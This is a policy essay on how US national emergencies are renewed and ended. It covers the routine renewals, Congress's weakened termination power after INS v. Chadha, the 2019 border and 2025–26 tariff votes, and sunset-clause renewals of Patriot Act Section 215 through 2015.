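Jimmy Carter declared the oldest emergency still in effect on 14 November 1979, after Iranians seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. His order froze Iranian government property. The hostages came home in January 1981 under agreements between the two countries, but every later president has renewed the emergency. The notice of 5 November 2025 extended it beyond its 46th anniversary.

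The 1979 emergency still has practical effects. In 2019 a US court sentenced an Australian exporter in an IEEPA case, and FAS pointed out that the prosecution depended on that emergency.

In November 2017 the White House (2017) wrote that the emergency over Iran had to continue because relations "have not yet normalized" and the process of implementing the 1981 agreements was "ongoing". The government may still have needed the legal authority for these reasons, since the two countries had claims to settle. But unfinished business is a modest reason for an emergency, and an emergency renewed for that reason could last as long as the two governments stay on bad terms.

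Bill Clinton declared a second emergency concerning Iran on 15 March 1995. The justifications in its renewal notices changed with US policy. In January 2017, under Barack Obama, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* acknowledged that the 2015 nuclear deal was keeping Iran's nuclear programme peaceful, but stated that "certain actions and policies" of the Iranian government still posed an unusual and extraordinary threat. In March 2018, under Trump, the White House (2018) renewed the emergency, citing ballistic missiles, support for terrorism and human rights abuses.

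The sentences that follow are nearly identical in both years. The president states that the emergency "must continue in effect" beyond the coming anniversary, continues it for one year, and distinguishes this renewal from that of the other Iran emergency the previous November. Somebody revised the description of the threat, so the notices are not pure boilerplate. Still, they present the threat as a conclusion, in words taken from IEEPA, without explaining what had changed since the last renewal or what the sanctions had achieved.

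A recent notice gives even less detail about each emergency. On 12 January 2026 Trump renewed five measures together, covering the southern border, drug cartels, and the conduct of Canada, Mexico and China. The notice in the Federal Register restates why he adopted each measure a year earlier, then justifies all five renewals in one sentence, which says that the circumstances "continue to pose unusual and extraordinary threats". It gives Congress no information on whether border crossings had fallen or whether Canada had done anything to meet the president's complaints.

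These renewals are routines rather than decisions, by the signs set out earlier. The notice contains little or no new information, and renewal leaves the terms unchanged. Presidents change sanctions through separate orders, which they can issue at any time of year. The president can refuse to renew an emergency, but no one independent of the president can.

### Expiries by accident and by neglect

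Since a missed notice ends an emergency, a clerical error could in principle end a sanctions programme. In one such accident, according to the Brennan Center, the 1995 Iran emergency "technically lapsed for two months in 2018", because the previous renewal, dated 13 January 2017, lasted one year and the next did not come until 12 March 2018.

This is probably a mistake. The Act measures the year from the anniversary, which is 15 March. The January 2017 notice came 61 days before that date, inside the window, and continued the emergency "beyond March 15, 2017". The emergency therefore ran until 15 March 2018, and the next notice appeared in the *Federal Register* a day earlier. If each year ran from the date of the notice instead, an emergency would lapse whenever a president signed later than the year before.

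The supposed lapse seems to have had no consequences. A real one would have been serious, because the Act lets a president continue an emergency but has no procedure for reviving one that has lapsed, so the president would have needed a new declaration. The March 2018 notice continues the old emergency in the usual words, and the list records four later orders that expanded it, the latest in February 2026.

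An order of 17 April 1980 added prohibitions on dealings with Iran and may have created an emergency separate from the one declared in 1979. Carter revoked the prohibitions in January 1981 but left the emergency in effect, and the Brennan Center can find no sign that anyone later continued or terminated it. If it was a separate emergency, it should have expired on its first anniversary, in April 1981. The lack of a renewal notice had no visible effect, because the prohibitions had already been revoked and the 1979 emergency still covered the frozen property.

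In June 2000 Clinton declared an emergency to protect Russian government property connected with a programme for disposing of uranium from nuclear weapons. It expired on 21 June 2013 and is the only one of the 91 on the list recorded as having ended under the anniversary rule. The property remained protected because Obama had declared a new emergency covering it in June 2012. He revoked that emergency in May 2015.

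Three more recent emergencies also have no recorded renewal or termination. They concern the H1N1 influenza pandemic (2009), foreign equipment in the electricity grid (2020) and supplies of critical minerals (2020). Under the Act they should have ended on their first anniversaries. They are the best candidates for cases in which the sunset clause worked as intended, ending a power because nobody thought it worth renewing. The influenza case fits especially well, since the pandemic had passed. Trump issued the two 2020 orders, which came up for renewal under Biden, who had already suspended the electricity order for 90 days in January 2021.

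The last two entries without a notice are a 2024 order on access to Americans' personal data and a January 2025 order on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity order amended an older emergency that presidents have kept renewing, and the data order may similarly depend on another emergency.

At most seven emergencies have ended because a president did not renew them, and none of those endings is known to have stopped a measure that a president wanted to keep. Presidents have made nearly 600 renewals. Comparing the two counts is an imperfect measure of how seriously presidents take the decision, because a president who wants to end an emergency can revoke it on any day without waiting for the anniversary. The 32 presidential endings show that presidents reconsider some emergencies, but give little sign that the yearly deadline was the cause.

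### Whether sanctions justify the long renewals

The best defence of renewing emergencies for many years is that sanctions need a standing legal basis, because IEEPA powers are available only while an emergency is in force. A bank that has frozen a foreign official's account needs to know that the freeze will still be lawful next month, and a government that hopes to trade sanctions relief for better behaviour cannot let the sanctions lapse first. Wars, nuclear programmes and corrupt governments can last for decades. On this view, "emergency" is a legal technicality, and the yearly notice is a simple way to avoid disruption.

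The wording of the Act may add to the risk of disruption. Its savings clause protects pending cases, penalties already incurred and rights already acquired, but the clause appears in the passage on emergencies ended by Congress or by presidential proclamation, and the paragraph on anniversaries does not repeat it. A court might well apply the same protection to an emergency that expires. Still, after an accidental lapse, a defendant charged with breaking sanctions could argue that the clause does not apply, which would not be possible after a deliberate termination.

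The defence is an argument for lasting sanctions, but not for basing them on a declared emergency. In 1976 government departments that had come to depend on emergency statutes for their daily work made the same argument to the committee. It agreed to exempt some statutes and delay the end of the old emergencies to avoid disrupting essential activities. In the longer term, though, it wanted departments to seek any permanent laws they needed, and it told Congress to examine those requests closely and keep permanent law separate from emergency law. By that standard, a sanctions programme expected to last for decades belongs in an ordinary statute, whose terms Congress would have to debate.

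Defenders can reply that a president can lift emergency sanctions in a day when a foreign government changes course, whereas a statute is hard to repeal. That flexibility is a real advantage, but Congress could provide it without yearly emergency declarations by passing a permanent law that lets the president suspend or end sanctions.

The defence also does not cover every renewal. In 2014 Obama ended the main provisions of a 2003 emergency that protected Iraqi oil funds and other property. He left the emergency itself in place, perhaps because a second 2003 order still relied on it, and presidents have renewed it every year since. On 20 February 2026, the day the Supreme Court decided a challenge to tariffs imposed under IEEPA, Trump ordered an end to certain tariff actions under emergencies including the one he had declared in April 2025 to impose tariffs in response to the trade deficit.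 He renewed that emergency for another year on 24 March.

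## How Congress can end a national emergency, and why it seldom does

Congress can vote to end a national emergency at any time, not just when the president renews it each year. It has succeeded once, in 2023, when President Biden signed a resolution ending the COVID-19 emergency. It has never ended one against a president's wishes. Since the mid-1980s, doing so has required a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

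### The original check

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which required a simple majority in each chamber but not the president's signature. Lawyers call this a legislative veto because it lets the legislature cancel an executive action.

The Act also set deadlines, which still apply, to stop opponents from blocking a vote on a resolution. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures* reprints them. A committee has 15 calendar days to report a resolution, and the full chamber then has three days to vote. The same limits apply in the other chamber, so an unamended resolution should take about 36 days. If the two chambers pass different texts, negotiators have six days to agree on one, and the chambers have six more to vote on it.

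The drafters modelled this fast track on the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which lets Congress challenge a president's use of troops. According to a 2025 Congressional Research Service report, the earlier law's drafters wanted to prevent obstruction by filibuster, the Senate practice of prolonging debate to block a vote, or by a committee that failed to act. But each chamber can set aside the 1976 Act's deadlines by a recorded vote, and the Act acknowledges that each may change its own rules at any time.

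### How the president gained a veto

The Supreme Court's 1983 decision in *INS v. Chadha* concerned an immigration law that let either chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision to suspend someone's deportation. The Court held that Congress could not reverse the executive in this way, because a measure has legal force only if it passes both chambers and then goes to the president to sign or veto. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but does not go to the president, so the reasoning also invalidated Congress's power under the National Emergencies Act to end an emergency with one.

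Congress amended the Act in 1985 to require a joint resolution, which goes to the president. The change came from Senator Charles Mathias, whose 1971 proposal had led to the Act. He argued that a concurrent resolution was constitutionally inappropriate for so grave a matter, and that the switch would make little practical difference. If Congress and the president disagreed, he said, they would reach the same impasse under either procedure, and Congress would need a two-thirds override or its control over spending to break it.

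Mathias was right that a concurrent resolution would have had no legal force after *Chadha*. Even so, Congress had much less power to end an emergency than under the 1976 arrangement. A president can now keep an emergency in force with the support of just over a third of one chamber, which is 34 senators or 146 representatives if every member votes. Congress's control over spending is often a weak substitute, because sanctions cost the government little to maintain and tariffs bring money in.

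Dayton (2023), in the House subcommittee testimony *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system*, argued that the ruling made a limited grant of power far broader than Congress had intended. Congress could have compensated by requiring its approval for an emergency to continue, as several later bills proposed. Instead, the 1985 amendment kept the default that an emergency the president renews continues unless Congress ends it, even though ending one had become much harder.

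### The six-month review

The Act has a second safeguard. Within six months of a declaration, and in every six-month period after that, each chamber "shall meet to consider a vote" on whether to end the emergency. Romano Mazzoli, a Democratic representative from Kentucky, told the House in 1975 that this would require Congress to take up the question every six months. He said members were deliberately forcing themselves to deal with emergencies and would share the blame as well as the credit.

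The Act's wording is weaker than his description. It requires each chamber to meet to consider a vote, but not to hold one, and it sets no consequence for failing to meet.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee carried out the review at first. It met in two consecutive six-month periods in 1979 and 1980 to consider the Iran emergency, and each time its leaders wrote to President Carter that ending it was not warranted. The committee's chairman, Frank Church, had helped lead the inquiry that produced the Act. The Congressional Research Service found no public record of Congress or any committee meeting again to discuss ending an emergency until October 2005. The emergencies in force in June 2026 had passed almost 600 anniversaries in total, so with a review due every six months, they alone should have prompted nearly 1,200 reviews in each chamber.

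On 20 October 2005, Representative George Miller introduced a resolution to end the emergency that George W. Bush had declared after Hurricane Katrina. Bush revoked his proclamation on 3 November, one day before the committee's 15-day deadline, and Miller then dropped the resolution. The deadline may have influenced Bush, but the timing alone can't show that it did.

Both chambers now seem to treat the review as an opportunity to vote rather than a duty. Mazzoli had expected at least one vote every six months, but the Senate appears to guarantee no more than one. When a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency reached the Senate on 2 February 2023, senators had already voted on the same emergency the previous November, within the same six-month period. The new resolution apparently could not use the fast track until the next period began on 13 March, and it left committee 15 days later.

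### What became of the resolutions

By February 2025, members of Congress had introduced 16 resolutions to end a national emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. Thirteen received some floor action, five passed at least one chamber, three passed both, and one became law. No resolution has followed the statutory fast-track procedure from start to finish, because the chambers have preferred to set their own terms for each debate.

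The only resolution ending a national emergency to become law followed almost two years of attempts. Representative Paul Gosar introduced a resolution to end the COVID-19 emergency in May 2021. The next month the House, then under Democratic control, passed a rule suspending the fast-track procedure for that resolution. Gosar introduced an identical one two days later, and the House suspended the procedure for all resolutions on the COVID-19 emergency. The Senate voted to end the emergency in March 2022, by 48 to 47, and again that November, by 62 to 36, but the House took up neither measure.

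In early 2023 the House, now under Republican control, passed a new Gosar resolution by 229 votes to 197. The Senate agreed by 68 to 23, and Biden signed it on 10 April, two months after issuing his own notice to continue the emergency. Congress needed his consent because it lacked the votes to override a veto. The Senate margin was large enough, but the House was 55 votes short of the 284 required, two-thirds of the 426 cast.

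On 18 July 2023, the House rejected five resolutions to end older sanctions emergencies, a result that presidential vetoes cannot explain. The resolutions, which concerned the Democratic Republic of Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, were the first termination resolutions directed at emergencies under IEEPA. Each got half an hour of debate and no more than 30 votes, with at least 381 members opposed. The Iraq resolution lost by 26 to 394, even though President Obama had ended that emergency's main provisions nine years earlier.

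Most members evidently did not want to end these emergencies, which would probably have continued under an approval rule too, provided Congress found time to vote. The result is weaker evidence of whether members had examined each programme. They could vote only to keep an emergency unchanged or to end it outright, so a member who thought the Iraq emergency overdue for revision could not vote for that.

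Since that count, members have introduced at least seven resolutions on tariff emergencies alone. The Senate passed four of these and the House one, but none had become law by June 2026.

### The border emergency of 2019

The emergency that Donald Trump declared at the southern border on 15 February 2019 is the clearest example of what the veto changed. Majorities in both chambers voted to end it twice in one year, but it remained in force. The Congressional Research Service reports the vote counts, from which we can calculate how many votes were needed to override the veto each time.

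| Vote in 2019 | To end the emergency | To keep it | Needed to end it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House, 26 February | 245 | 182 | 214 | Passed |
| Senate, 14 March | 59 | 41 | 51 | Passed |
| House override, 26 March | 248 | 181 | 286 | Failed |
| Senate, 25 September | 54 | 41 | 48 | Passed |
| House, 27 September | 236 | 174 | 206 | Passed |
| Senate override, 17 October | 53 | 36 | 60 | Failed |

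Trump vetoed the first resolution to end the emergency the day after the Senate passed it. The House, where the resolution had started, fell 38 votes short of overriding the veto. The Senate fell seven votes short of overriding his veto of the second. The emergency lasted almost two years, until Biden took office.

Dayton points out that under the original 1976 rule, the emergency would have ended on 14 March 2019, 27 days after Trump declared it, because both chambers had passed the same resolution by then.

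An approval rule would also have ended the emergency. Under such a rule, the emergency could have continued only if both chambers voted for it. If every member had taken the same side as in the first round, the motion to continue would have lost by 182 votes to 245 in the House and by 41 to 59 in the Senate. Defeat in either chamber would have been enough for the emergency to lapse at the rule's deadline, and Trump would have had no resolution to veto.

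Members might have voted differently if the vote had been decisive, since some may have felt free to oppose the emergency knowing that a veto would preserve it. But for the emergency to survive under an approval rule, at least 32 representatives and nine senators would have had to change sides, with the vice president breaking the Senate tie. The House showed no such shift in the override vote. Members knew by then that two thirds would end the emergency, and support for ending it rose slightly, from 245 to 248. This is limited evidence, since few of them can have expected the override to succeed.

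A veto raises the number of votes needed to end an emergency, and the expectation of one can also make those votes harder to get. *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs*, a Council on Foreign Relations commentary on a later vote, argues that the near certainty of a veto discourages members of the president's party from voting to end an emergency they privately dislike, because they would anger the president and their own voters without changing the outcome.

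The Senate's timetable in 2019 shows that the fast track had some effect. In March and again in September, the Armed Services Committee gave up the resolution after exactly 15 days. Senators had agreed on the terms of debate in advance, but the statutory deadline would have forced the resolution out of committee even without that agreement.

### Tariff emergencies and days that did not count

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He relied on emergencies concerning illegal drugs, the trade deficit and the conduct of particular countries. For example, he imposed the 25 percent tariff on most Canadian goods under an order of 1 February 2025 about the flow of fentanyl across the northern border.

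The Senate voted 51 to 48 to end the Canada emergency in April 2025, with four Republicans joining every Democrat, according to the trade publication Inside Trade. In late October senators passed three more resolutions in one week. ASA's *Update on Tariffs* (2025), a trade association's bulletin, gives the votes as 52 to 48 on Brazil, 50 to 46 on Canada again, and 51 to 47 on the worldwide tariffs. Republicans held the Senate, but their leaders could not prevent these votes because a termination resolution leaves committee automatically after 15 days. It also needs only a simple majority, not the 60 votes that most bills require to end debate.

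In the House, the majority's leaders have far more control. A resolution does not leave committee automatically, but after 15 calendar days any member can move to bring it to the floor. Speaker Mike Johnson and House Republicans kept that motion from becoming available by passing rules that stopped days from counting toward the 15. Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026) dates the first of these rules to March 2025 and the second to April.

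A third passed in September, but only after Johnson shortened it to win over three Republican dissenters. Roll Call gives its end date as 31 December 2025, while Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026) gives 31 January 2026. In either case, House leaders had delayed the vote for most of a year, when the Act's timetable would have brought it to the floor in under three weeks.

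The Act permits these rules, since it recognizes each chamber's right to change its procedures. Democratic majorities had already switched off the fast track for the border emergency in 2019 and the COVID-19 emergency in 2021. But the 2019 rule also scheduled a House vote on ending the emergency, while the 2025 rules prevented any vote.

Johnson tried again on 10 February 2026. He put a ban lasting until 31 July into a rule for debating three unrelated bills, so that members who opposed the ban had to vote against the whole package. Thomas Massie, a Republican, complained that the measure "literally says a day is not a day". He and two other Republicans voted against the rule, which lost 214 to 217.

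Republican leaders were waiting for the Supreme Court to rule on whether IEEPA allowed tariffs at all. Representative Tom McClintock, who described himself as sceptical of tariffs, thought it unwise to change anything before then. But waiting was not neutral, because importers were still paying the tariffs. The case was also about the meaning of IEEPA, while Congress's job under the Act is to decide whether an emergency should continue.

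The House finally voted on the Canada resolution on 11 February. Representative Gregory Meeks, who had introduced it the previous spring, argued that Canada supplied less than 1 percent of the fentanyl on American streets and that tariffs had cost the average family almost $1,700 in a year. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, replied that the vote was not about tariffs and repeatedly asked Meeks whether 5,000 fentanyl deaths a year in New York counted as an emergency. The debate, printed in the Congressional Record, lasted about an hour and included more argument about whether an emergency existed than any of the president's renewal notices.

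It also exposed a weakness in termination resolutions. A legislator who thought that fentanyl was an emergency but that taxing Canadian imports was a poor response could not use the resolution to end only the tariffs, because it ended the emergency and every measure that depended on it. The administration might also have argued that the resolution left the border emergency declared in January 2025 untouched, because it named only the February order. That order expanded the January emergency, according to notes to the statute in Counsel Stack's *Declaration of national emergency by President*.

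The resolution passed by 219 votes to 211, with six Republicans in favour and one Democrat against. The Los Angeles Times' *House votes to slap back Trump's tariffs on Canada* (2026) reported that Trump threatened Republicans who opposed his tariffs with "consequences" at the next election. Overriding a veto would have required 287 of the 430 votes, 68 more than the resolution received. The Senate vote in October had been 14 short of two thirds.

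### What the Supreme Court ended

Nine days after the House vote, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize a president to impose tariffs. The vote was 6 to 3 (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The law lets a president "regulate" imports during an emergency, and the administration had argued that this included taxing them.

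Trump signed an order the same day ending the IEEPA tariffs and directing agencies to stop collecting them as soon as practicable. But the underlying emergencies "remain in effect and shall not be affected by this order" (quoted in EY, 2026). Any measures in the earlier orders other than the tariffs also continued (KPMG, *President Trump EO ending tariffs imposed under IEEPA*, 2026).

The Court's ruling therefore ended one use of the power but left every emergency in force. It did not depend on whether fentanyl or the trade deficit was an emergency. The president can still use the declarations to block property, restrict financial transactions or take other steps that IEEPA permits, and he can keep renewing them.

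Had the Canada resolution become law, it would have ended every measure that rested on that emergency, including those unrelated to tariffs. But it would not have affected tariffs under other emergencies, and nothing in the National Emergencies Act would have stopped Trump from declaring a new emergency over Canada and imposing the same tariffs again. The Court's ruling went much further on tariffs than any vote Congress had taken, because it prevents Trump and later presidents from imposing them under IEEPA, whatever emergency they declare.

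Soon after the ruling, Trump imposed a new 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world, according to the Government of Canada's *U.S. Supreme Court Decision on IEEPA Tariffs* (2026), but he could not base it on IEEPA. The ruling still probably removed most of the pressure on Congress to reconsider the emergencies, since importers and consumers had been complaining about the tariffs rather than the declarations. Three days before the decision, a House member had introduced a resolution to end the emergency behind the worldwide tariffs. It was still in committee in May, when PolicySoup's *Terminating the national emergency declared to impose global tariffs* (2026) listed no hearings or meetings on it.

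## Expiry dates in US surveillance law, 2001 to 2024

To end a national emergency, Congress has to pass a law that the president will probably veto. By contrast, some of the surveillance powers Congress granted after the attacks of 11 September 2001 lapse on a fixed date unless both chambers vote to renew them. The agencies that use these powers, mainly the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA), can lobby for renewal but cannot extend the powers on their own.

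The two most disputed surveillance provisions with expiry dates are Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Between 2005 and 2024 they had 15 renewal deadlines in total, counting short extensions. Congress met 12 of these and missed two by a day or less. It missed the March 2020 deadline for Section 215 and has not restored the provision since.

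### What the two powers allowed

FISA, enacted in 1978, governs spying inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides the government's applications in secret and usually hears only from the government. Before 2001, the FBI could use FISA to get records from only four kinds of business: common carriers, hotels and similar places, storage firms, and vehicle rental firms (Liu, 2021, *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*). The FBI also had to give specific facts suggesting that the person concerned was a foreign power or its agent.

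Section 215 removed both limits. A judge could now order anyone to hand over "any tangible things", such as a hotel bill or a diary. The FBI only had to state that it wanted them for an investigation into terrorism, spying or foreign intelligence. Librarians objected so strongly that people called it the library provision, although the original text did not mention libraries.

Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, covers the contents of messages and calls. According to *FISA Fact Sheet 702*, by the campaign group Citizens for Renewing America, the government can make American communications companies hand over the communications of foreigners whom it reasonably believes to be abroad. It doesn't need a warrant for each target because the surveillance court approves general certifications. Foreigners also write to Americans, so Americans' messages end up in the database too. The main dispute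 at recent renewals has been whether the FBI should need a warrant to search the database for an American's messages.

### The 2001 list and the 2006 renewal

The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire on 31 December 2005. Besides Section 215, these included Section 206, which allows "roving" wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to the next. In 2004 Congress added a "lone wolf" provision with the same expiry date. It permits surveillance of a foreigner suspected of terrorism without evidence of a link to any foreign group or government. Liu suggests Congress may have set the dates because of worries about civil liberties.

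The House passed a renewal of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions by 251 to 174 in mid-December 2005. On 16 December, its supporters in the Senate won only 52 of the 60 votes they needed to end debate. That morning the *New York Times* had reported that the NSA was wiretapping some calls without warrants, and at least one senator said the report had decided his vote. Without an agreement, Congress then passed two stopgap extensions, the first to 3 February 2006 and the second to 10 March.

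The renewal that followed in March passed the Senate by 89 to 10. It made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent. Only Section 215, Section 206 and the lone wolf provision still had an expiry date, which moved to the end of 2009. The renewal also tightened Section 215 by requiring the FBI to give facts showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant to an investigation. One of three senior FBI officials had to approve requests for library, medical, tax and some other sensitive records.

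Senators had new information, refused the first version and got different terms, so this was not a routine renewal. The sunset clause had served as a trial period of about four years for 14 provisions, which now became permanent. But Congress renewed Section 215 just before the government began using it in a way few members could have foreseen.

### The secret use of Section 215

On 24 May 2006, about eleven weeks after the renewal, the surveillance court first allowed the NSA to use Section 215 to collect telephone records in bulk. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), a federal agency that reviews counter-terrorism measures, phone companies sent the NSA nearly all their call records every day. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years.

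An analyst could search the database starting from one number if a designated official agreed there was reasonable suspicion linking it to terrorism. The search returned every number that had been in contact with the first (one "hop"), then all of their contacts (a second hop), then all of theirs (a third). If each phone had been in contact with 40 others and none of the contacts overlapped, three hops would return about 65,000 numbers.

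The government had collected these records since late 2001 on the president's authority alone, which he renewed every 30 to 45 days. The surveillance court then renewed its own order every 90 days, and had done so 41 times by the spring of 2015, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *ACLU v. Clapper* (2015). Despite the frequent renewals, no judge wrote an opinion for the first seven years explaining how Section 215 allowed the programme. The judges did enforce some conditions, and in 2009 one of them found that the NSA's systems had never been adequately designed to follow the court's rules, but the bulk collection continued.

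That case depended on the word "relevant", which Congress had added in 2006 to limit the power. The government argued that everybody's call records were relevant to terrorism investigations because officials might need to search them later. A member of Congress who read the statute would have had little reason to suspect that the government read it this way.

### The extensions of 2010 and 2011

As the next deadline approached at the end of 2009, both chambers had bills pending to amend the three remaining provisions. Congress instead put a two-month extension into the annual defence spending bill. Legislators attach renewals to must-pass bills like this one because they feel unable to vote such bills down.

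In February 2010 Senate Democrats gave up on new privacy protections because they could not find 60 votes. The Senate then passed a one-year extension of the expiring Patriot Act provisions by voice vote without debate, as the Associated Press' *US Senate Votes to Extend Patriot Act* (2010) reported. The extension replaced the text of a bill on Medicare payments to doctors. The House debated it for an hour the next day and passed it 315 to 97, three days before the provisions would have expired.

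A year later the House had a Republican majority, and its leaders tried to renew the provisions by a fast procedure that requires two thirds of the votes. The vote was 277 to 148, seven short of the number needed. The Washington Times (2011) reported that the House passed the bill by 275 to 144 six days later, under the ordinary rules. Congress settled on a three-month extension to 27 May. Senator Richard Durbin said he would support it because it gave the Senate time to consider the law properly.

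According to the House debate in the Congressional Record's *PATRIOT Sunsets Extension Act of 2011* (2011), the House used some of that time for three subcommittee hearings on the Patriot Act and a classified briefing for all members of the Judiciary Committee. But leaders left the votes until 26 May, the day before the deadline. The Senate voted 79 to 18 to end debate, set aside two amendments by large majorities, and passed the renewal by 72 to 23. With the provisions due to expire at midnight, the House allowed one hour of debate and no amendments, then voted 250 to 153 in favour. President Obama was in France, so a machine signed the bill for him. Newsday's *Obama's autopen signs Patriot Act extension* reports that the White House announced the signature minutes before midnight.

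The text changed one date to another in two places, extending the powers for four years. Alternative bills by Senator Patrick Leahy and Representative John Conyers would have renewed the provisions for two and a half years and required the FBI to explain in writing why it thought the records were relevant. Representative Sheila Jackson Lee told the House that the Obama administration supported these proposals. Representative Jared Polis asked why Congress should renew the lone wolf provision when the government had never used it. Representative Lamar Smith, who led the case for renewal, replied in effect that the law should not expire at midnight because the terrorist threat would continue.

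Support among House members who voted had fallen from 76 percent the year before to 62 percent. So the votes were more than a formality, but most opponents did not know the main use of the powers they were arguing about.

### What members could find out

The intelligence and judiciary committees knew about the phone records programme and had the surveillance court's first order and the government's application for it. Other members of Congress could not read either document, but the government prepared a five-page paper for them before each renewal.

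Members learned from the paper that the orders covered "substantially all of the telephone calls handled by the companies", including calls within the United States. But the paper contained no legal analysis, so it did not explain how a law about relevant records could cover nearly everyone's. It also did not explain that one search could expose the calling records of thousands of people. Members had to read it in a secure room, for a limited time, and could not copy it or take notes away. The Second Circuit later noted that they also could not discuss it with their staff.

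In 2010 every member of Congress could read the paper on these terms. In 2011 the Senate's intelligence committee shared the new version with all senators, but the House committee did not share it with other representatives. Members who had joined the House that January and did not sit on the informed committees could therefore read neither paper, although officials offered briefings.

Public information about the government's use of Section 215 was misleading. In March 2011 a senior Justice Department official told Congress that the government used it to collect such things as driver's licence, hotel and car rental records. Infowarrior's *There’s a Secret Patriot Act, Senator Says*, a repost of a press article, quotes this testimony and a warning by Senator Mark Udall that the law gave the government access to "a cellphone company's phone records". Udall sat on the intelligence committee,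 and his example closely matched what the government was doing.

His colleague Ron Wyden went further on the day of the vote. He told the Senate how Americans would react when they learned of the government's secret interpretation of the Patriot Act: "they will be stunned and they will be angry." *In Speech, Wyden Says Official Interpretations of Patriot Act Must be Made* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2011), which contains the text of the speech, also describes an amendment he and Udall had filed. It would have required the attorney general to publish the official interpretation of the law, without describing any particular programme. They held it back after the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, promised a hearing the following month, and the interpretation stayed secret for two more years.

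The 2011 deadline gave Wyden an audience in the Senate, and he said about as much as he lawfully could, but he could not reveal the secret, which was the one fact that might have changed other members' votes. Under these conditions the renewal was close to routine, at least for most of the House. Members could have refused it, and some wanted to, but they decided without essential information and changed only the expiry date.

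### The court's answer in *ACLU v. Clapper*

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a surveillance court order that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had leaked. It required the phone company Verizon to hand over all its call records every day. Six days later the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a Verizon customer, sued.

The leak made the lawsuit possible because it revealed an order that covered the ACLU's own calls. A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had rejected a challenge to Section 702 because the people suing could not prove that the government was watching them.

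The government argued, among other defences, that Congress had already approved the programme. American courts presume that legislators know how officials and judges have interpreted a statute. If Congress re-enacts the statute unchanged, courts may infer that it accepts the interpretation. Congress had renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, while the programme was running. The surveillance court accepted this argument in August 2013, as did a federal judge in New York that December when he dismissed the ACLU's case.

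On 7 May 2015, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit disagreed. It held that Section 215 did not authorize the programme, because records could not be relevant to an investigation that did not yet exist. The judges expected Congress to hold a substantial debate and use unmistakable language if it wanted so large a change in Americans' privacy.

The judges held that renewal could not fill this gap, citing the established rule that re-enacting a law cannot change its plain meaning. Courts usually presume that Congress accepts an existing interpretation when it re-enacts a law, but the judges said this presumption depends on the interpretation being public. Interest groups can then study it and complain to their representatives, so silence from Congress may mean that there is little objection. In this case the public knew nothing about the interpretation, and many members of Congress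 knew little or nothing. The uproar after the leak showed that a lack of opposition did not explain Congress's silence.

The government reasonably replied, and the court partly conceded, that judges do not normally count how many legislators had read about an interpretation. It would be hard to run a legal system if they did. The argument is stronger for 2010 than for 2011, because in 2010 any member could have gone to the secure room. But even a member who went would have found only a description of the programme, with no legal theory to approve or reject.

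The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had reached the same conclusion the year before. It also pointed out that Congress had only postponed Section 215's expiry date in 2010 and 2011, without re-enacting the section.

If the government had won this argument, a sunset clause could have expanded a power. The government could have adopted a broad secret interpretation of the law, briefed a few committees, and treated the next extension as consent. The court's ruling prevented this for secret interpretations but left open the possibility that renewal could approve public ones. Stewart Baker, a lawyer in private practice, predicted in Law360's *NSA Data Collection Ruling To Fuel Congressional Action* (2015) that a renewal without changes that year could well count as approval, because by then everyone knew how the programme worked.

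### The lapse and reform of 2015

The reform effort began well before that year's deadline. In January 2014 President Obama cut the number of hops from three to two and required a judge to approve each phone number before the NSA searched for it. That month the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board recommended ending the programme. It had found no counter-terrorism investigation in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome, although two of its five members did not join its analysis.

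The House passed a reform bill in May 2014, but some of its original supporters had abandoned it because of changes made before the vote. In November the Senate took up a stronger version, called the USA FREEDOM Act. Senators voted 58 to 42 in favour of proceeding, two votes short of the 60 needed. In early 2015, a year after its report, the board listed its recommendation to end the programme as "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015).

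The appeals court ruled 25 days before Section 215 was due to expire on 1 June. It did not order the NSA to stop, leaving Congress time to act. One of the judges, Robert Sack, pointed out in *ACLU, et al. v. Clapper, et al* that Congress could either pass a new law overruling the decision or end the programme.

The House passed a new version of the USA FREEDOM Act on 13 May by 338 to 88. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to renew Section 215 unchanged. Early on 23 May the reform bill won 57 votes in the Senate, three short of the 60 it needed, and a two-month extension won 45. Senators then left for a holiday week, and the three provisions lapsed on 1 June. The next day the Senate passed the House's bill by 67 to 32, and Obama signed it that evening.

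Under the Act, the phone companies kept their own records. The NSA could get them only with a court order based on a specific term, such as a phone number, and could go no further than two hops from that term. The Act also required the government to review important surveillance court opinions for publication. It extended all three provisions until December 2019.

Bulk collection continued for another 180 days while the NSA changed over to the new system. The ACLU asked the appeals court to stop it at once. *CA2 Denies Injunctive Relief in ACLU v. Clapper* (Jurecic, 2015) reports that the court refused in October because the new Act authorized collection during the changeover. The same judges had earlier refused to treat the 2010 and 2011 renewals as congressional consent to the programme, but they accepted that Congress had consented in 2015, after debating it in public.

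### The lapse of 2020

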